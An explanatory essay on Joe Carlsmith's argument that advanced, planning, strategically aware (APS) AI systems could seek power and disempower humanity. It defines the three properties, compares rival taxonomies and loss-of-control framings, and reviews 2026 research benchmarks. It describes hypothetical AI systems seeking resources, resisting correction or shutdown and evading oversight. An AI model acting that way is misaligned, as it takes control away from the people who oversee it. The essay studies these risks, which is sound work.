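# Advanced, planning, strategically aware (APS) systems: the class of AI that arguments about power-seeking are about

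## The argument and the three properties it relies on

An APS system is an AI system with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Roughly, it is better than any person at some kinds of work that bring power, it plans how to achieve results, and it knows enough about the world to see how more power would affect its plans. The term comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) argues step by step that APS systems with the wrong objectives could permanently disempower humanity.

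Carlsmith has a doctorate in philosophy from Oxford, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*, and wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that has since become Coefficient Giving. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) recounts that he joined in 2019, when the organization was starting a team to examine the beliefs behind its priorities, with a focus on very powerful AI. He writes that the team wanted its reasoning to be clear to a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the staff, so that the outsider could either come to agree or say where it went wrong. This aim probably explains why the report numbers its premises and gives a probability for each. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, to work on the document that sets out Claude's intended character.

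The report appeared as a public draft in April 2021. In the announcement, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Carlsmith wrote that its views were unstable and were his own rather than Open Philanthropy's. A version followed on arXiv in 2022, and one that Carlsmith describes as less than half as long as the original appeared in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad for Oxford University Press.

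### Six premises about one kind of system

The argument has six premises, all about what will happen by 2070. Carlsmith chose that year because many of his readers can expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. The percentage after each premise is the probability he gave it in 2021, assuming the earlier premises are true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems (65%).
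2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems (80%).
3. APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed will be much harder to build than APS systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, say more than a trillion dollars of damage in total (65%).
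5. Some of that power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach (95%).

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. He asks readers not to rely heavily on any of these numbers, since his own high-end figures multiply to about 40%.

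Premises 1 to 4 mention APS systems by name, and premises 5 and 6 refer to the power-seeking by those systems and the disempowerment it causes. The definition of APS systems therefore determines which systems the argument covers. If nobody can build APS systems, premises 2 to 6 have nothing to apply to, and a disaster caused by any other kind of system would fall outside the argument. Carlsmith accepts that systems outside the class might also seek power, which is partly why he treats his 5% as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI.

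Some short statements of the argument don't mention strategic awareness, one of the three properties it relies on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the premises of the 2025 chapter as claims about "relevantly powerful and agentic AI systems", wording that Carlsmith also used in the abstract of the 2021 report.

### The three definitions

Systems with *advanced capability* "outperform the best humans on some set of tasks" that give significant power in today's world when done at a high level. Carlsmith has in mind tasks such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. A chess engine that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because winning at chess gives little power. A program that could win over voters or investors more reliably than the best human persuader would qualify. It would not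 have to be good at everything else, which is one reason Carlsmith does not use the terms "AGI" or "human-level AI".

Systems that engage in *agentic planning* "make and execute plans, in pursuit of objectives", and do so "on the basis of models of the world". The standard example is human planning. If you want to be in New York, you buy a flight, double-check when it leaves and wake up early to pack. A *world model* is whatever in a system lets it predict the results of its possible actions. Yours includes the fact that planes leave without late passengers. An *objective* is the set of criteria a planner uses to rank the outcomes it predicts. In this example, you rank being in New York above staying at home. An objective can be complicated, can change with circumstances, and need not exist as a written formula anywhere in the system.

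An agentic planner has *strategic awareness* if the models it plans with "represent with reasonable accuracy the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining power" over people and the real-world environment. Suppose two employees are planning the same week of deliveries. Both know the roads and the customers, but one also knows who controls the budget, what a promotion would make possible and how the firm dismisses people. Only that employee could work out that a larger budget would make the deliveries easier, or that being fired would put an end to them. For an AI system, Carlsmith's rough test is whether its models would let it answer a question like "what would happen if I had access to more computing power" about as well as a person could. The system must also use those same models when it plans.

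The three properties serve different purposes in the argument. In a March 2022 talk, Carlsmith described advanced capability as a way of saying that a system is powerful enough to be dangerous if it goes wrong. Planning and strategic awareness make power-seeking a concern in the first place. Power is of no use to a system that pursues no objectives, and a planner without strategic awareness might have much to gain from power but never take that into account.

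### Power, misaligned behavior and why a leak is different

Carlsmith uses *power* to mean anything, such as money, computing power or influence over people, that helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. Power is therefore useful almost by definition. *Instrumental convergence* is the more substantial hypothesis that agents with very different objectives will tend to seek power, because it helps achieve nearly all of those objectives. Carlsmith presents this as an empirical claim that could turn out false, and Thorstad disputes the inference that an agent will pursue power because power would help it.

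*Misaligned behavior* is unintended behavior that comes from problems with a system's objectives rather than from incompetence. An employee who finds a smart way to steal from the company is competent but has the wrong aim, and misaligned behavior resembles this more than it resembles an employee giving a bad presentation. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a stock was still trying to make money, so Carlsmith counts the loss as unintended but not misaligned. He admits that he has no rigorous method for tracing a failure to a system's objectives, and he relies on the intuitive distinction. This distinction is good enough for clear cases like the theft, but it will be harder to apply to AI systems whose objectives nobody can inspect.

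Plenty of misaligned behavior would not threaten humanity as a whole. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of them during certain storms. People in the other town may suffer badly, but the system is not breaking into extra computers to improve its calculations or fighting the engineers who come to take it off the grid. The harm it can do is limited by the control it already has. Carlsmith finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and fix such a problem before it became an existential one.

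Carlsmith singles out power-seeking because it would remove both of those limits. When a plane crashes or a nuclear plant melts down, the damage is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it does not *try* to spread or obstruct the people cleaning it up. An agent that wanted to keep its power would resist correction, and might do so with more intelligence than the people trying to correct it. Pathogens and computer viruses come closer to this, since they are good at copying themselves, but Carlsmith notes that they too lack the relevant kind of agency. An agent with all three APS properties would know that people might shut it down, could plan around their attempts, and would be better than they are at some of the skills that determine whether they succeed.

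### Reinforcement learning and language-model agents

Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, is one of two ways of building AI systems that matter for deciding what belongs in the class. A system acts in an environment, often a simulated one, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Training then adjusts the system's *policy*, its mapping from what it observes to what it does, so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Carlsmith illustrates this with an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders received reward for staying out of sight, and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team received reward directly for touching the objects, but the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers responded by using a ramp to get in, and the hiders then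 learned to seize the ramp first and lock it inside their room.

Carlsmith reads this as a rudimentary case of AI systems discovering that resources are useful, but adds that it is unclear how much planning the systems were doing. His caution is warranted, because trial and error can reinforce a habit of grabbing ramps without any plan behind it. A system's objective may also differ from its reward, since designers choose the reward, while the objective is whatever criteria the trained system ends up planning by. In his talk, Carlsmith compared this with evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced humans who care about sex, food and status, and who use condoms.

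A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. On its own, it only produces a continuation of the text it is given. A *language-model agent* is such a model running in a loop with tools, memory and a task, so that its text causes actions. The ordinary software around the model, its *scaffold*, gives it the task and its notes so far, reads the reply, carries out any instruction in it, such as searching the web or running a program, and feeds the result back to the model for another round. If asked to book a flight, the model might first write a request for departure times, then compare the times that come back, then write the instruction to buy a ticket. The whole loop may count as an agentic planner even if the bare model does not, since on Carlsmith's definition an agentic planner can consist of interacting parts none of which is an agentic planner by itself.

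### How Carlsmith sorted the systems of 2021

Carlsmith gives thermostats, forest fires, bottle caps, balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random as examples of things that are not agentic planners under his definitions. A forest fire tends to bring about one sort of outcome fairly robustly, but nothing in it comes close to using a model of the world to choose what to do.

DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero count as planners. AlphaGo plays the board game Go, AlphaZero is its successor, and MuZero learns its own model of a game and uses it to plan moves. Carlsmith adds various self-driving cars, with less certainty. But a system can plan without modeling much of the world. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars lack it too, because as he understands them they combine map-based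 route planning with short-term predictions of behavior on the road, though he says he has not investigated this. He does not name MuZero here, but the same reasoning applies to it, since a model of chess or an Atari game contains nothing about money, computing power or the people who could switch the program off.

Carlsmith left open whether two well-known systems of the time, AlphaStar and GPT-3, did agentic planning. AlphaStar, also from DeepMind, plays the strategy video game StarCraft and carries out complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play. Carlsmith was unsure whether it does anything close enough to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and acting in light of them. A language model like OpenAI's GPT-3 might do something like agentic planning while producing text, but it may not be possible to tell from the text alone. Writing out a plan is not sufficient,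 because a model that supplies an excellent business plan when prompted has not thereby chosen its output to promote an objective of its own. Similarly, a model that had learned an accurate picture of the world from its training text would be strategically aware only if it used that picture in making plans. Overall, Carlsmith judged in 2021 that existing AI systems were some combination of non-planning and strategically unaware.

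## Why the argument is not about AGI or superintelligence

When Carlsmith wrote his report, people worried about powerful future AI already used several terms for it, including transformative AI, human-level AI, AGI (artificial general intelligence) and superintelligence. Carlsmith considers all four, mostly in footnotes, but doesn't base his argument on any of them. He thinks transformative AI is the wrong kind of category for a forecast, and that the other three require more than a system would need to be dangerous.

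### The four rival terms

The term *transformative AI* comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who used it for AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI that disempowered everyone would certainly qualify, but disempowerment is the outcome Carlsmith is trying to forecast. Because the term defines AI by its effects, it doesn't help identify in advance which systems could cause that outcome. A more mechanical standard, such as a particular rate of economic growth, would avoid this circularity, but AI might disempower people without ever producing that much growth.

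People use *human-level AI* in at least three ways. It can mean a single system that is, in some general sense, as intelligent as a human. It can mean a single system that can do anything a human can do, which leaves open whether that human is average, the best at each task or just anyone. Or it can mean a level of automation at which machines, without human help, do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. Carlsmith prefers the third meaning. It doesn't require one machine to do everything, since one could design bridges while another taught French. But it still requires more than the argument needs, because a single skill, such as winning over voters, could be enough to make a system dangerous.

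*AGI* is an even looser term. Some people use it to mean human-level AI, others a human-like ability to learn, and others systems produced by a particular training method. Sometimes, Carlsmith says, it just means "the big AI thing". His more serious complaint is that the usual contrast between AGI and narrow AI conflates the ability to *learn* tasks with the ability to *perform* them. A system might finish training able to do a hundred jobs and never learn another, while a different system might learn quickly but not yet have any useful skills. Advanced capability is about performance, so the second system would not have it.

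The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Most of those domains have little to do with taking power, so a system that could out-negotiate every diplomat would be no safer if it were bad at poetry. Others compare a superintelligence with human civilization as a whole. Carlsmith finds that comparison unclear, partly because civilization's abilities keep changing.

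Because "APS system" was a new term, the existing forecasts were about older concepts, such as transformative AI and AGI. Carlsmith supports his 65% for premise 1 with a model by Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a probability above 65% by 2070, and with the median date of 2038 for the first AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus. He also cites a 2017 survey of experts. Depending on how the question was worded, the median expert gave a probability of more than 30% or more than 50% that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. For the "full automation of labor" by the same year, the median was only 3% or 10%, although the two descriptions sound nearly alike. Carlsmith calls the experts' views inconsistent and gives the specific numbers little weight. None of these forecasts applies directly to APS systems, which can be less capable than most of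 the rival terms imply but must also plan and be strategically aware.

### A low bar and what it costs

A capability threshold can be too high, so that it excludes some dangerous systems, or too low, so that it includes some harmless ones. It is *necessary* for danger if every dangerous system meets it, and *sufficient* if only dangerous systems do. Carlsmith says he leans toward "necessary". He has yet to hear of a good threshold that is both, and he doubts one exists.

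This doubt is reasonable because the danger from a system depends on more than how capable it is. Carlsmith notes that the skills that bring power change as society and technology change. The number of systems also matters. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, that software is easy to copy, so a large population of cooperating AI systems might seize power through what they call "supernumerosity". The world could probably cope with one program that hacks slightly better than the best human hacker, but it might not cope with a million copies of that program.

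Because the bar is low, the class includes systems too weak to threaten anyone, perhaps even when many of them act together. Carlsmith warns readers to bear this in mind when they assign probabilities. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that people will be able to build very strong APS systems by 2070, a 15% chance that they will be able to build only weak ones, and a 35% chance that they will be able to build neither. Suppose also that strong systems would lead to catastrophe 10% of the time and weak ones never would. The risk of catastrophe is then 50% × 10%, or 5%. On Carlsmith's definition, premise 1 gets 65%, because weak systems count too. The other premises together should then get only about 7.7%, because the 65% includes cases where people can build only weak systems and no catastrophe follows. Someone who kept the 10% would overestimate the risk at 6.5%.

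So a low bar does no harm as long as the later probabilities reflect it. A bar that is too high is worse because it excludes risk that the later premises can't add back. If weak systems would lead to catastrophe one time in fifty, an argument about strong systems alone would leave out 0.3 percentage points of risk. This seems to me the best reason for Carlsmith's choice, though he doesn't give it in these terms.

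Carlsmith's preferred stricter standard is the automation reading of human-level AI. He doesn't build it into the argument because he thinks the threat could arise earlier, but he expects much of what he says to apply to stronger systems too. Those systems may even fit his case better in one respect. His argument draws partly on a comparison with how humans came to dominate other species, and he concedes that this comparison may require fuller automation of human abilities than his definition of advanced capability implies. For example, a program that is only the world's best persuader does not have the kind of advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees.

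### A narrow planner and a general system that doesn't plan

A program could break into computer networks better than any human team yet be unable to diagnose an illness, write a novel or drive a car. If it planned its attacks several steps ahead, with an accurate picture of what control over a bank's or a power company's machines would let it do and how the owners would respond, it would have all three APS properties. Almost nobody would call it AGI, and it would be nowhere near Bostrom's superintelligence. Bales and colleagues likewise say that the power-seeking argument in general does not rely on a unified notion of general intelligence. They say what matters is high capability at various tasks that are useful for gaining power, and they suggest the word "supercapability" for this. Although the hacking program can do only a narrow range of tasks, its knowledge has to be fairly broad,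 because a planner that understood only network protocols would not be strategically aware.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with the opposite combination, a "Scientist AI" that would understand the world without pursuing goals in it. Its world model would generate theories to explain the available observations. Its inference machine would take a question and a possible answer and return the probability that the answer is true, averaged over all the theories and weighted by how well each is supported. The training objective would have a single best solution, so each question would have one correct output. A system close to this solution would have almost no freedom to choose an answer for its effect on people.

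If the plan worked, the resulting system could be more general than the hacking program and better than any human at parts of science. It might also contain a lot of knowledge about power, including what would happen if an AI system acquired more computing hardware. It still wouldn't be an APS system, because it wouldn't use that knowledge to choose actions to pursue an objective.

Scientist AI is outside the class because it does not plan its answers to bring something about. A system that did could count as an agentic planner on Carlsmith's account, even if it could only answer questions. The separation between knowing and planning may be easy to undo. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have ordinary software carry out each answer, and feed the results back in. That loop could have all three properties even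 though nobody had changed Scientist AI itself. Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of Scientist AI to refuse dangerous requests, but they say that technical measures alone will not be enough.

### Later ways of sorting AI systems

Since 2021, other researchers have sorted AI systems by properties that overlap with Carlsmith's. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that make a system more of an agent. They are goal-directedness, long-term planning, underspecification (the degree to which the system can reach a goal without being told how) and directness of impact (the degree to which it affects the world without a human in between).

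*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems from 0 to 5 on four scales. Autonomy is how much a system does without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Goal complexity rises with a system's ability to break a goal into subgoals and balance them, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. Bengio and colleagues, in the paper that proposes Scientist AI, describe three "pillars of agency": intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system).

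| | Advanced capability | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Dropped | Kept, as goal-directedness and long-term planning | Dropped | Underspecification, directness of impact |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Replaced by generality, with no comparison to the best humans | Kept in part, as goal complexity | Dropped | Autonomy, efficacy |
| Bengio and colleagues | Kept in part, as intelligence | Loosened to goal-directedness | Not separate from intelligence | Affordances |

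None of the three lists strategic awareness separately, and this changes which systems look worrying. Of the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score, Waymo's self-driving car gets 4 each for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, matching or beating AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. It scores below the language models only on generality, with 2 to their 3. Carlsmith excludes self-driving cars from his class because he thinks they lack strategic awareness. I don't think these assessments conflict. A car that goes wrong can kill people, so regulators should care that it acts physically and with little supervision. But it has no model of what it could do with more money or with control of the company that runs it. The four scales help show how much harm a system could do with the control it already has, whereas strategic awareness bears on whether it would try to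 get more.

All three later schemes include a system's opportunities to act, which Carlsmith deliberately leaves out of his definition. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. The example is a fair reason for limiting what AI systems can do, but a weaker reason for putting opportunities into the definition, because clever systems can often act through people. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy scale, a system that works only through human intermediaries can score at most 4, the same score as Waymo's car, however persuasive it is. Carlsmith's argument accounts for opportunities later, in premise 4, which is about APS systems that people have deployed.

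Chan and colleagues differ from Carlsmith most in their purpose. Their list is meant to cover ordinary harms too, so it makes sense that they drop the capability bar. They treat agency as a matter of degree and compare systems at the same task. In a literature review, a search engine leaves its user to pick out the papers, while a more agentic system would take the topic and do the searching itself. Many of the harms they describe need no superhuman skill. A recommendation system that trains on long-term engagement, for instance, has an incentive to change what its users want. Power-seeking appears only briefly, as one of several harms that might emerge. They also suggest that society might choose a level of agency above which it would forbid AI systems in areas such as energy, finance and the military, so a scale of agency may still need a cutoff when it is used to make rules.

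Bengio and colleagues' argument is the closest in structure to Carlsmith's. They claim a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one of them would prevent most kinds of loss of control. They also doubt there will be a definite "AGI moment", and expect risk to rise steadily as skills like persuasion and hacking improve. But their notion of goal-directedness is much weaker than agentic planning. A system is goal-directed in their sense if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. Their example, a classifier that puts twice as much weight on one category as on another, has a bias but doesn't plan.

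Governments more often speak of *loss of control*. The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment that Bengio chairs, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 edition says this could happen if systems become able to, among other things, evade oversight and carry out long-term plans. Computer Weekly reports that the 2026 edition judged systems not yet capable of this and found too little evidence to say when or how they might be. Like transformative AI, loss of control is defined by a result, although the abilities listed in the 2026 report include planning. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, found that some other definitions implicitly include failures that happen in current systems, while others apply only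 to highly advanced or even superintelligent AI. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both deal with loss of control, so this disagreement could affect what developers have to test for.

### Catastrophes without an APS system

A narrower definition has the opposite drawback, because some routes to catastrophe may involve no APS system. Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI system that is better than any human at hacking and swaying public opinion, but that makes no plans of its own. The agency's officers decide which governments to infiltrate, when to lie low and what to do when somebody notices. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, worked somewhat like this, since only the people behind it understood international politics. If the officers used a far more capable tool to take permanent control of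 the world, everyone else would be as powerless as if a misaligned AI had done it.

This could also happen sooner, because people would not have to wait for AI systems that plan and understand power. How much sooner depends on whether advanced capability arrives well before agentic planning. That is far from certain, because the leading companies are increasingly focused on building systems that plan and act for themselves, as Bengio and colleagues point out.

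Carlsmith says that his version of the worry is not the only one, and that AI could lead to existential catastrophe in other ways. Bales and colleagues likewise set malicious misuse aside without suggesting that it is a smaller risk. Limiting the argument this way is reasonable, but it means that Carlsmith's overall estimate covers only one kind of catastrophe, and anyone who wants the total risk from AI has to add the others.

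I don't think the agency and its AI system together count as an APS system. The case for counting them is that the software supplies the capability, the officers supply the planning and strategic awareness, and Carlsmith allows an APS system to consist of interacting parts. But he counts nations, corporations and other agents made centrally of people as human, while noting that this doesn't make them harmless. He also says that a system with advanced capability should more or less fully automate the tasks in question, and this one doesn't if officers have to make the strategic decisions. Even if the combination did count, the rest of the argument would not apply to it. Premises 3 and 4 are about AI systems that seek power in *unintended* ways because of problems with their objectives, but these officers intend every step.

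The difference also matters in practice. Officers have to communicate with one another and with their tools, which leaves evidence for investigators, and they can direct only so many systems at once. Laws and access controls are familiar ways to restrain people, but none of these constraints is a method for giving an autonomous system the right objectives.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without any human or AI planning a takeover. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot run without human work. In the United States, pay for labor makes up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%, so businesses need people both as workers and as customers. If AI takes over the work, most people lose their wages,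 and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. It could share the profits out, but people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues say that each AI system could be following its instructions throughout. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies scenarios of this kind, likewise describes gradual loss of control as unintentional, caused by many agents, and lacking a single defining event. In 2023, Chan and colleagues had similarly suggested that separate groups might each hand important decisions to AI because it was in their interest, until people collectively lost the ability to govern themselves.

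As his example of the electrical grid shows, Carlsmith doubts that people would fail to correct a problem if no AI system were fighting to keep its power. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition can prevent correction even without such resistance. A company that keeps humans in charge loses business to one that doesn't, a country that holds back falls behind its rivals, and the people who would want to reverse the process have less and less money and political influence. This is a serious answer, but it assumes that the pressure to automate will stay strong for a long time and that governments will fail to coordinate against it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI while human influence declines.

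Gradual disempowerment does not require planning or strategic awareness, but it requires more capable AI than Carlsmith's argument does. AI would have to be the more competitive choice in almost every role that people now fill, not just superhuman at one skill. This is close to the automation threshold that Carlsmith considers too strict to require.

The gradual route might also produce APS systems along the way. Carlsmith observes that human abilities and values constrain today's corporations in ways that would not apply to fully non-human ones. A company could replace its staff with AI one department at a time while it continued to lobby governments and buy competitors. Once people were no longer a central part of the company, Carlsmith would have no reason to keep counting it as human. By then the company as a whole might well have all three properties, even if none of the AI systems inside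 it did.

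## Advanced capability: which tasks count and how the bar is set

To have advanced capability, a system must outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith expects such a system to automate those tasks almost fully. He admits that the standard is imprecise and says readers can use a more precise one if they want, since his discussion doesn't depend heavily on the details.

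This was easier to accept in 2021, when AI systems were much further from the bar. By late 2026 they had beaten experts at some parts of the tasks on Carlsmith's list but still failed at others, so whether any system meets the bar depends on how you read the definition.

### What the phrases leave open

The main difficulty with the definition is that it sets no minimum size for a task. Pocket calculators have outperformed the best humans at arithmetic for decades. Engineers need arithmetic, and engineering brings power, but skill at arithmetic brings little power by itself. The tasks that count must be large enough that doing them well brings power with little else needed. Running an election campaign is large enough, proofreading its leaflets is too small, and talking to one voter for ten minutes is somewhere in between.

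Carlsmith doesn't put a figure on "significant power" either. He considers the danger from such systems in aggregate, so a skill can count even if a single copy of the system could do little with it.

"The best humans" could mean the best individual, the best organization or the best people equipped with AI. If it meant people equipped with AI, the bar would rise every time AI improved, which fits poorly with the phrase "today's world", written in 2021. The more natural comparison is with people using roughly the tools of that time, and some experiments approximate this by forbidding human participants to use AI. The choice between individuals and organizations is harder, and Carlsmith doesn't settle it.

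### Why the standard refers to the world of 2021

Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed a draft of Carlsmith's report by answering Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, found a three-part definition inelegant. He suggested merging two of the parts by defining an APS system as one that can accurately predict which actions would probably give it very significant, long-lasting power over its users. Carlsmith replied that he meant "advanced" to compare capability with the present-day world. This allows for a future in which people build APS systems that would have been powerful in 2021 but don't get much power because everyone has strengthened their defenses.

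Suppose a program built in 2035 could break into most of the bank networks of 2021, but can't get into any banks in 2035 because they all run software that finds and repairs the flaws first. The program still has advanced capability on Carlsmith's definition.

Fixing the standard this way keeps premise 1 (people will be able to build APS systems) separate from premise 5 (some of their power-seeking will grow until it disempowers nearly everyone). If advanced capability meant being able to seize great power in whatever world the system operates in, part of premise 5 would be true by definition. Someone who expected good defenses to contain these systems would then have to deny that APS systems existed, even though the actual disagreement is about how much they could achieve.

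A definition based only on 2021 would also miss skills that become valuable later. Skill at tricking other AI agents into handing over money would have earned almost nothing in 2021, because hardly any agents controlled money, but it could earn a great deal in a world where many do. It therefore seems best to treat Carlsmith's list of domains as a set of examples.

### Passing a test and automating the work

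Garfinkel also pointed out that individual people mostly don't perform the tasks on Carlsmith's list. His example was the continued development of the International Space Station, where new designs and physical objects come from thousands of people with different skills and knowledge, together with many pieces of software. Carlsmith agreed that this was notable.

A test usually gives one person a well-defined problem and marks the answer. An AI system could outscore each of a space station's engineers on an exam in that engineer's specialty and still be unable to develop the station. That work also includes deciding which modules the station needs, noticing when one team's design change breaks another team's design, and finding out why a supplier's part keeps failing. Garfinkel thought a single large neural network might one day do all of this, but he expected an automated development process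 to consist of many distinct parts, much as the human one does.

The requirement of almost full automation matters for safety because people can obstruct a system that depends on them. For example, human technicians can refuse to run its laboratory. The system might pay or mislead them, but needing their help still makes taking power considerably harder. Outperforming people is therefore different from replacing them, and evidence that a system can do one is often poor evidence that it can do the other.

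### Scientific research

AI systems have most clearly gone beyond the best humans in mathematics, where the comparison doesn't need a human control group. If good mathematicians have failed to solve a problem for decades, a system that solves it has done something they could not. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 26, 2026) announced three results by the company's models. One was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, which also settles the Kakeya conjecture in geometry. Another refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The third concerned the mathematical existence of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together.

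OpenAI described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organize groups to interpret them. The models had automated the discovery of the results, but people still had to turn them into something the field could understand and use. Proving a theorem, even a very hard one, also brings little power by itself.

In physics, two experiments from autumn 2026 tested some of the same models and produced very different scores. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished research problems with answers that would be easy to check but hard to guess. They collected 50, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. One problem is to redo a published calculation about black strings, which are relatives of black holes, in four dimensions instead of five. An author of the original paper took about a day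 to adapt his own work, and Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days.

The agents could search the web and write programs, and they got no hints. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems for less than $3 each on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Without web access, both solved 46. Astra at first appeared to have made several more mistakes, but the specialists rechecked and found errors in their own solutions. Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so small differences between the scores mean little.

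No physicists took the same test, so the comparison with humans relies on the specialists' estimates. The comparison is still fairly convincing, because the problems span so many fields that no physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations. They add that calculation comes late in the scientific process, after somebody has built a theory, asked a good question about it and turned that question into something calculable. In their experience, agents asked to invent problems dwell on details that physicists find uninteresting, and are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first one is too hard.

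*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke et al., 2026) tested much more of that process. For the test, 42 physicists turned their own past research into 56 projects. An agent received a brief like one a senior scientist might give at the start of a project, then had up to ten hours to read the literature, choose a method, do the research and write a paper. It passed only if its numbers were correct and its work met every requirement that the project's author considered essential.

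Opus 5.5 did best, passing 27.4% of its 168 attempts, and Astra passed 23.2%. Opus got the numbers right in 45.8% of attempts, but about two fifths of those attempts still failed on something essential. The physicists then studied a set of Astra's attempts by hand and found that its failures came less often from gaps in its knowledge of physics than from weak reasoning (48% of failed attempts), poor intuition about what mattered (34%) and trouble finding or using the key literature (27%). In one typical failure, the agent checked its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not expose the mistake.

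These pass rates don't show that a physicist would have done better in the same ten hours. The original projects took about 270 days on average, and no human repeated them under the agents' conditions. The physicists' own papers scored 96.2% on the grading criteria that applied to them, but the same physicists had written those criteria, so the comparison isn't independent. The experiment does show that the best agents of late 2026 could not reliably take over a physics project from its opening brief. Together with Chandra and colleagues' results, this indicates that research systems outperform the best humans on some well-posed problems but are well short of full automation.

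### Engineering

AI research is partly engineering, and experimenters have directly compared models with skilled people in this field. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments and learn from the results. They wrote eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. In each run, the model under test described the experiments to run, and a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results. The run ended after 40 hours of use of one H100, a powerful AI chip, or after 120 hours in total.

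At least two of 24 human experts attempted each task with the same coding system and the same budgets. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn took the best human attempt on each task as the standard and calculated a *compute multiplier*:

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needed to reach a score ÷ chip time the model needed to reach the same score

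If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Averaged over the tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied widely from task to task. A run cost about $282 on average with Opus and $9,123 with a human expert.

This is good evidence that the model beat strong professionals at one important part of the job. It is less certain that it beat the *best* humans, because the best of a few recruits on each task is unlikely to be the best person in the world at it. The experts also kept some advantages. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

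Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a major component that was new to the literature. The human submissions had no such component either, so the result doesn't show that models can only recombine what people have already invented. Eight tasks with a budget of 40 chip hours may not require new inventions.

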